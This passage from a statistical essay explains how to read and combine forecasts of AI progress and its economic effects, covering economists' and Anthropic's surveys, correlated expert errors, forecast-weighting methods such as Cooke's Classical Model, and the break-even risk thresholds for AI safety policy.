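| They disagree about its effects | both 20% | Ana 6.5%, Ben 3.5% | both 2% | 2.9% and 2.3% |

The overall forecasts can't show which kind of disagreement it is, but the conditional ones can. A variance decomposition does the same for a whole sample. Variance is a measure of spread, the average squared distance from the mean. Imagine picking an economist at random, using her probabilities to pick a scenario, and then drawing a growth rate from the range she gave for that scenario. Repeating this many times produces a wide spread of growth rates, and its variance divides into four parts. For growth to 2030, these are:

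| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from individual economists' own uncertainty rather than from disagreement among them. Their disagreement about economic effects is about fifty times as large as their disagreement about AI progress. The pattern is similar for employment, inequality and household income, and for the other groups.

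The share for disagreement about AI has a simple formula. If $m_R$ is the average growth forecast in the rapid scenario, $m_O$ is the average in the others (which the researchers merged for this purpose), and $p$ is the probability that an economist gives to rapid progress, the contribution is

$$(m_R-m_O)^2\,\operatorname{Var}(p)$$

In the first row of Ana and Ben's table, the growth rates are 3 points apart and each probability is 0.1 from the average, so the disagreement about AI progress contributes $3^2\times0.1^2=0.09$. In the second row, the disagreement about progress contributes zero and the disagreement about effects contributes $0.2\times1.5^2=0.45$.

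Ana and Ben's overall forecasts are equally far apart in both rows, so the method may overstate the role of disagreement about effects. It measures that disagreement within the rapid scenario, without allowing for how unlikely the scenario is. But because the scenario's average probability is 14%, this could exaggerate the disagreement by a factor of about seven at most, which is far too little to explain a ratio of fifty.

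The formula also shows how the figure can be as low as 0.3% even though the economists disagree about AI. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability below 17%, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. This disagreement matters little because the published shares imply that $m_R$ is only about one point higher than $m_O$. If the gap were about seven points, the same disagreement over AI would matter as much as the disagreement over its effects. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect rapid AI progress to bring very fast growth, even though he is wrong about these economists.

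Anthropic published three economic scenarios in September 2026. In the most extreme one, the economy grows by 15% a year (Fortune, 2026). Replacing the 3.3% growth that economists forecast for Karger's rapid scenario with 15%, and changing nothing else, would raise their combined forecast for 2030 from 2.5% to 4.1%. The two scenarios differ somewhat, though, because AI already does almost all knowledge work in Anthropic's, while in Karger's it can do that work but doesn't necessarily do it.

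### Anthropic's employees and the public

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026. The two groups had very different expectations of AI:

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |
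| Say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use it at work | 59% |

But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The researchers conclude that employees seem to have the same theory of the labour market as everyone else and differ only in their experience of what AI can do.

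This is consistent with the economists' study, even though it seems to support Cunningham. Two groups can differ mainly over AI even if the members of each differ mainly over economics. Sacher's team compared the averages of two groups that one would expect to be far apart on AI, while the decomposition compares members of the same profession with each other.

People can disagree a lot about unemployment even if the link is similar in both groups. Suppose people in both groups expect half a percentage point more unemployment for every extra ten points of their own work that they expect AI to be able to do. On average, US workers expect AI to be able to do 28% of their work by 2030 and employees expect 75%, so employees would expect about 2.4 points more unemployment. Individuals in either group could still be five points above or below what this pattern predicts. The Anthropic result is about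 how much expected unemployment rises with expected AI capability, and Karger's is about how widely individuals vary around that pattern.

According to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median US adult's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Everyone's answers went through the same equations, so the gap can't show whether people disagree about economics. The biggest contributor to the gap was how much time people thought AI would save, which is arguably as much a question about AI's effects as about its abilities.

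The 5.4% growth figure is also the model's output rather than anyone's forecast. When Karger's team asked members of the public directly about growth to 2030, the median answer was 2.4%. The two samples answered at different times, and one figure is for a single year while the other is a five-year average, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of three points. Either people haven't worked out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, or the model omits things they expect to slow growth. The model's results for unemployment are much less dramatic. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts the unemployment rate implied by the typical respondent's answers at around 5%.

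Anthropic has a financial interest in these results because it sells AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that by late October the company had filed an S-1, the document a company submits to US regulators before selling shares to the public. High expectations for AI could make those shares more valuable. Like the heads of AI companies, Anthropic's employees could be both biased and well informed. It is slightly reassuring that Charles Jones, whose own models of weak links predict slow growth for decades, co-wrote the study.

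The surveys also differed in that the public could answer "don't know" to some questions, while employees could only skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know" when it was offered. Sacher's team excluded these answers, so the 39% who expect Nobel-level discoveries might be only about a third of all the adults surveyed. Excluding them slightly understates the gap between the groups. The public's views seem fairly stable. In a second sample in September, the implied growth rate was 5.6%, although the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose to 44%.

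### When the halves don't fit

The weighted average is right only if the people supplying the probabilities and those supplying the growth rates have the same scenarios in mind. "Rapid" has no upper limit in Karger's study, so one person may picture AI that barely passes the threshold while another pictures AI far beyond it. An economist's 3.5% growth forecast for the first case shouldn't be weighted by an AI researcher's probability for the second.

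Each scenario also combines software with robots, which may not advance together. Judging by their written reasons, most participants who departed from the descriptions assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that different readings of the scenarios explain little of the disagreement about economic effects. That is plausible, but participants could report only the assumptions they noticed making. A better test would give a random half of the economists a rapid scenario without robots and see how much their growth forecasts changed.

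Asking one profession about AI progress and another about its economic effects can also lose information about how the two forecasts are related. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 50% chance and expects it to add 10 points to growth, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects it to add 2. Multiplying each expert's own numbers gives 5 points and 0.2 points, which average 2.6. Averaging the probabilities and the growth effects separately, and then multiplying, gives only 1.8. The difference matters if the first expert expects both things for the same good reason, such as having seen AI speed up research at her company. However, few people know enough about both AI and economic growth to forecast both reliably, and someone who is overconfident about one may well be overconfident about the other. In Karger's study, economists who thought rapid progress more likely also forecast slightly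 higher growth overall, but their forecasts overlapped a lot with those of economists who thought it less likely.

People can also give conditional answers that conflict with their overall forecast. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and her growth forecast for that scenario has a standard deviation of 3 points. The scenario alone contributes at least $0.4\times3^2=3.6$ to the variance of her overall forecast. If her overall forecast has a standard deviation of only 1 point, and therefore a variance of 1, her answers contradict each other. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of the economists' forecasts failed this kind of test, and the public's tended to fail more often. The curves that the researchers fitted to people's answers may have caused some of these failures.

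The researchers left the impossible forecasts out of the decomposition, so its results describe the more consistent economists. They had also run simpler checks during the survey and let respondents correct forecasts that didn't add up. This is an advantage over ESPAI, which did not show respondents most of their contradictions. But it makes the close match between the two halves of the economists' forecasts less impressive, because the checks helped some economists achieve it.

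## How much weight a survey should get

Readers can multiply AI researchers' probabilities by economists' growth rates because these are estimates of different things. A survey, a panel and a model often produce different estimates of the same thing, and a reader who wants a single date can take a weighted average of those estimates.

A source should get less weight if its random errors are large or if its errors overlap with those of another source. A reader who knows about a survey's bias can correct its forecast dates instead of giving it less weight.

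### What 1,714 respondents are worth

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel. If $n$ people make unrelated errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, their average has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If the errors of the 1,714 researchers behind the 2047 date for HLMI were unrelated, that date would be about 41 times as accurate as one researcher's forecast.

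But AI researchers read the same papers, and one breakthrough can surprise them all. Let $r$ be the correlation between any two respondents' errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)}{n}$$

An average of $m$ fully independent people has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. The two are equal when $m$ is

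$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

which is the effective number of experts. If $r$ is 0.2, the 1,714 respondents count as about five. However many more people answer, the number can never rise above $1/r$. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind and called them "remarkably low".

| Respondents | $r=0.05$ | $r=0.2$ | $r=0.39$ |
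|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 14.5 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,714 | 19.8 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

With $r$ at 0.2, the first 50 people provide almost everything that the survey can offer as a forecast. (As evidence of what researchers believe, 1,714 answers are still worth far more than 50.)

ESPAI's respondents could have strongly correlated errors even though they disagree widely, because the correlation depends on how far each answer is from the truth. A shared mistake could make everyone's date ten years later than it would otherwise have been, and the dates could still be spread over a century. So nobody can calculate $r$ from the survey answers alone, and the 0.2 is only an assumption.

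The 0.39 in the last column comes from other fields. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined 40 panels in which 698 experts had estimated quantities that later became known. He recorded where the true value fell within each expert's range of uncertainty, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. Larger panels didn't have smaller average errors, and agreement within a panel didn't predict accuracy. These experts weren't forecasting AI, but like AI researchers, they shared training and literature, so 0.2 may well be too low for surveys of AI researchers.

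### Combining a survey, a panel and a model

In this invented example, three sources estimate how many years away a milestone is. People tend to misjudge long waits by more years than short ones, so it makes sense to use natural logarithms, which measure errors as factors, such as "twice too long".

| | Log of years | Years | Standard error of log | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.8 | a factor of 2.2 |
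| Panel | 2.7 | 14.9 | 0.6 | a factor of 1.8 |
| Model | 2.3 | 10.0 | 0.7 | a factor of 2.0 |

The survey's standard error of 0.8 already allows for errors that respondents share. It would be right if each respondent were typically wrong by a factor of six and all 1,714 together counted as only five independent respondents. Treating all 1,714 as independent would reduce the standard error to 0.04 and give the survey 99% of the weight.

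If the three sources' errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to $1/\sigma^2$. That gives 1.56 for the survey, 2.78 for the panel and 2.04 for the model, or weights of about 24%, 44% and 32%. The weighted average of the logs is 2.69, which corresponds to 14.8 years.

Now suppose that the survey's and the panel's errors have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because both groups rely on the same benchmarks. The economists Bates and Granger published a method in 1969 for combining forecasts with related errors. Within the pair, the survey's share is

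$$\frac{\sigma_p^2-r\,\sigma_s\sigma_p}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_p^2-2r\,\sigma_s\sigma_p}=\frac{0.36-0.288}{0.64+0.36-0.576}\approx 17\%$$

where $s$ stands for the survey and $p$ for the panel. Together they have a standard error of 0.59, hardly better than the panel's 0.60 on its own. Weighting the pair against the model then gives the second row of this table:

| Correlation of survey and panel errors | Survey | Panel | Model | Result |
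|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 44% | 32% | 14.8 years |
| 0.6 | 10% | 49% | 42% | 13.2 years |
| 0.75 | 0% | 58% | 42% | 12.6 years |
| 0.9 | −32% | 92% | 40% | 10.8 years |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

The survey is as accurate in the third row as in the first, but it now gets no weight. If the panel's forecast is too late by some amount, the survey's forecast is, on average, too late by $r\sigma_s/\sigma_p$ times that amount. At a correlation of 0.75, this factor is 1. The survey's error is then the panel's error plus noise, so a reader who has the panel's forecast learns nothing more from the survey.

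At 0.9 the multiplier is 1.2, so the survey's date errs in the same direction as the panel's, but by more. Here the survey's date is later than the panel's, which suggests that the panel's date is also too late. The best forecast is therefore earlier than both, which means giving the survey a negative weight. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, had already found that combined forecasts are quite sensitive to the degree of dependence between sources.

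The survey's zero weight depends just as much on the assumption that the panel is more accurate. In general, the survey's weight reaches zero when the correlation equals the panel's standard error divided by the survey's, which here is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If both had a standard error of 0.7, they would get equal weight at any correlation below 1. At a correlation of 0.75, each would get 27% and the model 47%. Panels haven't clearly been more accurate than surveys about AI so far, so the existence of a panel isn't enough reason to ignore a survey.

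The example also favors the model by assuming that its errors are unrelated to anyone else's. Some models take important inputs from the same kind of experts who answer surveys.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Double counting can mislead people even when the sources agree. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how a decision-maker should combine the opinions of experts who rely partly on shared information.

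Suppose two forecasters want to know how often AI milestones arrive earlier than expected. Each looks at 15 past milestones, ten of which are the same. Eight of the ten shared milestones came early, as did two of the five that each forecaster looked at alone, so both report that 10 out of 15, or 67%, came early. Together they looked at 20 different milestones, of which 12, or 60%, came early. Averaging their reports gives 67% instead of the correct 60% because it counts the shared milestones twice.

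No weighted average of the two forecasts could have corrected this, since both forecasters gave the same number. A reader would need to know which cases they had looked at, which is a good reason to ask for written explanations. LEAP collects these, but ESPAI mostly doesn't.

The same problem arises when a reader combines ESPAI, LEAP and a growth model. If METR's chart of time horizons influenced all three, they agree partly because of that chart. The chart may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources.

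### Correcting a bias

Suppose past forecasts show that the survey's dates are too late by 0.4 on the log scale, or a factor of about 1.5. Subtracting 0.4 lowers the survey's estimate from 3.2 to 2.8, or from 24.5 years to 16.4. With the independent weights, the combined forecast falls from 14.8 years to 13.4. If the panel has the same bias and is corrected too, the combined forecast falls to 11.3 years. A bias that several sources share can therefore matter more than the exact weights.

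However, a short record gives a poor estimate of the 0.4. Correcting a forecast removes the bias but adds the error in the estimate of the bias, so on average the correction helps only if the true bias is larger than the standard error of the estimate.

Suppose past errors have a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale and ten milestones have been settled. If the ten errors are independent, the estimated bias has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32. If the true bias is 0.4, correcting forecasts by the estimated bias is only just worthwhile. But if one acceleration in AI progress affected many of the milestones, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ten errors are only as informative as 1.8 independent ones. The standard error rises to 0.74, and the correction will on average do more harm than good.

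A cautious reader could subtract part of the apparent bias. If she thought beforehand that a survey like this might easily be biased by 0.4 in either direction, the best correction is

$$0.4\times\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2+0.74^2}\approx 0.09$$

This changes 24.5 years to 22.4. With ten independent milestones she could subtract 0.25, which gives about 19 years.

A short track record also makes any bias towards late dates look larger than it is, because the milestones that arrive early are the first to be settled. Respondents may already have corrected themselves. They moved their forecast for HLMI 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, so adjusting the new date for mistakes in the 2016 answers may make the same correction twice.

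Even economists with a much longer record have gained little from correcting forecasts for past errors. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, used about 45 quarters of US growth forecasts from four well-known economic models. After they corrected each model for its average past error, the combined forecasts became slightly worse. The models had little bias, so most of the correction was probably noise.

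### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Past errors could also determine the weights. Bates and Granger's formula needs only the sources' error variances and correlations, and economists have estimated these for many kinds of forecast. But complicated weights have repeatedly done worse than a simple average. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015).

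Clemen and Winkler, for example, combined forecasts from four economic models using weights estimated from the previous 20 quarters, then tested them on quarters they hadn't used. For nominal growth one quarter ahead, the weighted forecasts missed by 4.23 percentage points on average and the simple average by 3.55. The simple average was more accurate in seven of their eight comparisons, which covered two measures of growth at four forecast horizons. The weights changed a lot from quarter to quarter because the models' errors were highly correlated, and small changes in a high correlation have a large effect on the weights. Weighting each model only by its own accuracy, ignoring the correlations, did about as well as the simple average.

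The invented survey, panel and model show how this can happen. When the survey and panel have a correlation of 0.6, the best weights give a standard error of 0.45, and equal weights give 0.48, which is only 6% worse. If an analyst mistakenly estimates the correlation at 0.9 and uses the weights from the last row of the table, her standard error is 0.53. She loses more by departing from equal weights than she could have gained with the best ones.

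Smith and Wallis gave this explanation in 2009, according to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017). Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, calculated limits on how much the best weights could improve on equal weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, reports that this gain is often too small to make up for the errors in estimating the best weights. If all the sources are equally accurate and equally correlated with each other, the gain is zero, because equal weights are the best. Weights that suited old conditions may also not suit new ones after a sudden change in the economy. AI forecasting had a similar change in 2024, when progress sped up.

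In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) attribute more of the puzzle to method. They argue that the usual tests are too weak to detect when complicated weights are better, and that more efficient ways of estimating the weights avoid the puzzle. But their real-world example uses financial returns, which provide a new result every trading day. Even if they are right, their solution needs far more data than AI forecasters have.

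### Cooke's calibration questions

Better evidence for unequal weights comes from Roger Cooke, the mathematician who measured the 0.39 correlation. In his method, the Classical Model, analysts test each expert before deciding how much to rely on her. Experts answer the client's questions as well as calibration questions from their own field. The analysts know the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

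For every quantity, an expert gives three numbers, chosen so that she sees a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of the true value being lower. These divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If $s_i$ is the share that actually falls in interval $i$, $p_i$ is the share that should, and $N$ is the number of questions, the mismatch is

$$D=2N\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

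An expert's accuracy score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated person would have a mismatch at least as large as the expert's. Experts could score well just by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the accuracy score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are. The product sets each expert's weight, except that experts whose accuracy score is below a cutoff get zero weight.

Suppose two experts each answer ten calibration questions. The first expert's counts of true answers in the four intervals are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which give a mismatch of 0.9 and an accuracy score of about 0.83. The second expert's counts are 2, 2, 3 and 3, which give a mismatch of 10.6 and an accuracy score of about 0.014. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about 60 times the weight of the second, though her 90% ranges contained only three more of the true answers.

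In an early comparison by Cooke and Goossens, performance-based weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and Goossens tested the weights with the same questions and scoring formula they had used to set them.

Cross-validation is a fairer test, in which analysts set the weights with some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest, then repeat this with different splits. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 80% of the questions to set the weights, and performance-based weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions.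 Performance-based weights did better in 42 of them, which would happen less than once in five million times if the two methods were equally good.

Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable. Clemen held back one question at a time and found that performance-based weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but not across 40. Colson and Cooke reply that holding back a single question is unfair to their method, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises her weight when the method is tested on that question.

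Performance-based weights also do better in cross-validation because they give narrower ranges, not because they are better calibrated. Their average accuracy score on the held-back questions was 0.43, lower than the 0.54 for equal weights. The better choice depends on what the forecast is for, and a reader who mostly fears overconfidence might prefer the wider ranges that equal weights give.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in skill or only in luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel a thousand times. The real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas we would expect two or three if the differences were luck. About three-quarters of the experts had an accuracy score below 0.05, so weighting experts equally gives a lot of influence to people whose ranges are badly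 wrong.

This may explain why economists and Cooke reached different conclusions. The four economic models were all respectable and made similar mistakes, while Cooke's experts varied widely in quality. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found much the same with panels of language models. Equal weights did well when every model was strong, but Cooke's weights did clearly better when the panel included unreliable models.

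Individual weights can still be very unstable. One study on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. When different sets of 13 questions were used to set the weights, eight experts got some weight at least once, and the weights of seven of them ranged from 0 to 100%. As Cooke and colleagues admit, the tests support the method in general, not any particular set of weights.

### Whether AI forecasting has enough settled questions

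Cooke's panels have 14 calibration questions on average, and AI forecasting has had more than that for some time. LEAP alone asks five or six questions a month, so its organisers will soon have enough results to try giving their most accurate panellists more weight.

ESPAI can't score its respondents this way, because each respondent in 2023 forecast only four narrow tasks and most of those forecasts can't be settled precisely. Cooke and colleagues write that expert surveys "should be sharply distinguished" from their method, and they discourage sending a questionnaire to a large group to measure uncertainty. A future round of ESPAI could include calibration questions about the coming year, but even ten would take up much of a 15-minute survey.

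To weight whole sources against each other, analysts would need questions with answers from the survey, the panel and the model, and there are very few. The 38 settled questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* don't allow this comparison, because only some are about AI and all the forecasters were in the same tournament.

Suppose someone did find 20 questions covered by both a survey and a panel, and measured a correlation of 0.6 between their errors. Even if the questions were unrelated, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.8. In the invented example, the survey's weight could then be anywhere from 21% to −9%. The analyst would also have to estimate each source's accuracy, which would widen the range further.

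The questions are also related, because the same few improvements in AI models settled many of the recent ones. If the errors on 20 questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the questions provide about as much information as two independent ones. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction to Cooke's accuracy score for this kind of dependence. Such a correction can keep people from trusting the record too much, but it can't make up for having too few questions.

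Nearly all the settled questions are also short-term, so they are a poor basis for deciding how much weight to give a source's forecast of when HLMI will arrive. There are probably enough results in AI forecasting to identify a very bad source, such as one that repeatedly gives a 1% chance to events that then happen, but there are too few to show whether a survey should get 10% or 30% of the weight.

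### The weights that Epoch AI chose

People who want to combine AI forecasts therefore have to choose the weights themselves. In 2023, Epoch AI published one of the few explicit attempts, a review of ten forecasts of when transformative or general AI would arrive. Eight staff members rated how much they trusted each forecast.

Epoch AI separated forecasts that came out of models from forecasts that people had made by judgement, because people may already have taken the models into account. The staff gave these weights to the five judgement-based forecasts:

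| Forecast | 50% year | Average weight | Range among staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2022 | 2059 | 8% | 1% to 18% |
| Metaculus | 2039 | 23% | 14% to 40% |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 2043 | 40% | 24% to 55% |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2040 | 17% | 5% to 47% |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2060 | 12% | 2% to 25% |

The combined 50% year was 2045. The 738 researchers got a weight of 8%, half as much as one person, Cotra. This is defensible because a large group with shared errors may count as only a few people, and Cotra had spent much longer than 15 minutes on the question. But the staff gave Metaculus and Samotsvety high weights because they knew these forecasters and trusted their skill, though neither had a track record on when general AI would arrive. In the 2022 tournament, specialists were closer than superforecasters on all four AI benchmark questions, so 8% now looks a little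 low for the specialists.

The survey's exact weight made little difference. With Epoch AI's weights, the judgement-based forecasts combine to a 57% chance by 2050. Leaving out ESPAI and scaling up the other weights would make it 59%, and weighting all five forecasts equally would make it about 54%.

The models were far more sensitive to the staff's preferences. One person gave Cotra's biological anchors model 83% of the weight and another gave it 14%. Applied to the published probabilities, the first person's weights imply a chance of about 40% by 2050 and the second's about 16%. Epoch AI warns that the method of combining the models matters even more than the weights.

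Separating the models from the judgements removed only some of the double counting. Cotra's personal forecast came from an updated version of her model, and Karnofsky had drawn on several of the models in the review. Samotsvety chose its members partly for their success on Metaculus, and Samotsvety and Metaculus together got 63% of the weight. A reader commenting on the review's forum post, *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence*, wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were. Epoch AI's weights reflected trust in each forecast and did not adjust for overlap.

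### Weights without a record

A simple way to allow for overlap is to group the sources that share information, give each group equal weight, and divide that weight equally among its sources. In the invented example, the survey and the panel would form one group and the model another, so the survey and the panel would get 25% each and the model 50%. The combined forecast would be 13.8 years. If the survey and panel errors have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error is only 4% larger than with the best possible weights.

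Choosing the groups still takes judgement. A model whose main input came from a survey belongs in the same group as that survey, while two panels with different members and different information might deserve separate groups. A second survey of AI researchers should usually split the first survey's share, because otherwise each new survey would give researchers' views more weight.

When a survey, a forecasting panel and an economic model all estimate the date of a distant milestone, a quarter is a reasonable starting weight for the survey. The weight should be lower for next year's benchmark scores, because forecasters can use recent results that a 2023 survey couldn't include. It should be higher if the panel is small or its members mostly repeat what researchers say. If the only model depends on a number that nobody has measured, the model should get less weight, and the survey and the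 panel should both get more.

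## When the uncertainty in a survey changes a decision

A government would probably hire people who can test new AI models whether HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, 2047 or 2073, so it doesn't need to settle whether a survey deserves 10% or 30% of the weight. Uncertainty could change a decision about a five-year halt to training large models, which might be justified if the chance of disaster is 10% but not if it is 1%.

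### The probability at which a policy pays off

Let $p$ be the probability of a disaster, $L$ the loss if it happens, $r$ the share of the risk that a policy would remove, and $C$ the policy's cost. On average, the policy is worth its cost if

$$p\times L\times r>C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{L\,r}$$

Suppose a hypothetical policy costs 1 and cuts the probability of a disaster with a loss of 200 by a tenth. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the probability of disaster without the policy is above $1/(200\times0.1)$, or 5%.

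In ESPAI's 2023 round, Grace and colleagues used three wordings for the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment:

| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean | Benefit at the median | Benefit at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 2.0 | 3.9 |
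| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The policy costs 1, so two of the medians only break even, while the third median and all the means support it. People on either side can therefore quote the survey accurately, using a mean to support the policy or a median to oppose it. If the policy cost 0.2, the threshold would be 1%, which all six numbers exceed, so neither the question's wording nor the choice between mean and median would change the decision.

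Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because the rule multiplies by $p$. But if nine people say 1% and one says 50%, the mean is 5.9%, and the decision depends entirely on the person who said 50%. Anyone who suspects the highest answers are careless has a reason to prefer the median.

More respondents wouldn't settle this, because the mean for the first wording already has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. AI Impacts calls the 5% finding robust because four versions of the question, including one about the overall effects of HLMI, gave medians of 5% or 10%. This is good evidence that many researchers see a real risk, but it doesn't help much when the decision threshold is 5%.

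### What the example leaves out

All of ESPAI's answers could be wrong in the same direction. If they were ten times too high, the medians would be 0.5%, 1% and 0.5%, and even the cheaper policy would no longer clearly pass. Narayanan and Kapoor cite lower estimates from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. These estimates should be somewhat lower than ESPAI's because they leave out disempowerment. A policy that costs 0.2 passes on every ESPAI wording but fails on the superforecasters' answer, which gives an expected benefit of 0.076.

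Respondents may also share gaps in their knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those who hadn't heard of instrumental convergence might become more worried after learning the argument, or less worried if they found it weak, and their current answers can't show which.

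The share of risk removed, $r$, matters as much as the probability, and ESPAI had no question about it. If the policy removed a twentieth of the risk instead of a tenth, the threshold would double to 10%. If the policy increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI to do, $r$ would be negative, and a higher probability of disaster would strengthen the case against the policy.

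A policy may have benefits besides reducing the risk of disaster. For example, testing AI models for dangerous abilities might also uncover ordinary security flaws. If these side benefits are worth $b$, the threshold falls to $(C-b)/(L\,r)$. With $b=0.8$, the policy that costs 1 has a threshold of 1% instead of 5%. Once $b$ reaches $C$, the policy is justified whatever the probability of disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this kind, which help on balance even if the risk is negligible.

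### How much to spend

For most policies, a government also has to choose how much to spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites ESPAI's medians as a sign that experts take the risk seriously, but bases his main calculation on a risk of only 1% over about a decade. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

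Jones assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best level of spending then depends on the initial risk:

| Risk over the decade | Best spending each year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | nothing |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP |
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP |
| 2% | 23.2% of GDP |

These figures give no weight to future generations. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 0.24%.

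Putting ESPAI's 5% straight into the equation would give about 33% of GDP. But in the wording with a time limit, the 5% covers a century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% a decade, which gives 8.3% of GDP. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about 0.05% a decade, which gives 0%. These conversions are rough because the risk may well not be spread evenly, but they show how much a missing time limit can matter.

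The result depends just as much on how well the spending works. If it were five times less effective, the best amount would be zero even at a risk of 1%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including a risk from 0% to 2%. In 65% of them, the best choice was to spend at least 1% of GDP a year, and in 33% it was to spend nothing. So there is a strong case for finding out which safety measures work, regardless of how much one trusts the survey.

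### When to pay for a better estimate

Closer analysis is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Its value is the average gain from deciding after learning more, minus the gain from deciding now. If a study would reveal $p$ exactly, that is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\;p\,L\,r-C)\bigr]-\max\bigl(0,\;\mathbb{E}[p]\,L\,r-C\bigr)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the values that $p$ might have.

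An official considering the earlier policy that costs 1 might think the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 14%. The policy would lose 0.6 in the first case and gain 1.8 in the second, so adopting it now gains 0.6 on average. If she could learn the true risk first, she would adopt the policy only at 14%, for an average gain of 0.9. She should therefore pay up to 0.3 for a study that would tell her the true risk.

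Real studies are worth much less than a perfect one. A study that identified the right value 80% of the time would be worth only 0.06. One that was right 75% of the time or less would be worth nothing, because even if it pointed to 2%, she would still put the risk at 5% or more and have no reason to change her decision. Delay also reduces a study's value. If waiting for the perfect study meant she could remove only 8% of the risk instead of 10%, her average gain would be 0.62, barely more than the 0.6 from acting at once.

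If the policy cost 0.2, she would adopt it at either 2% or 14%, so the study would have no value for this decision.

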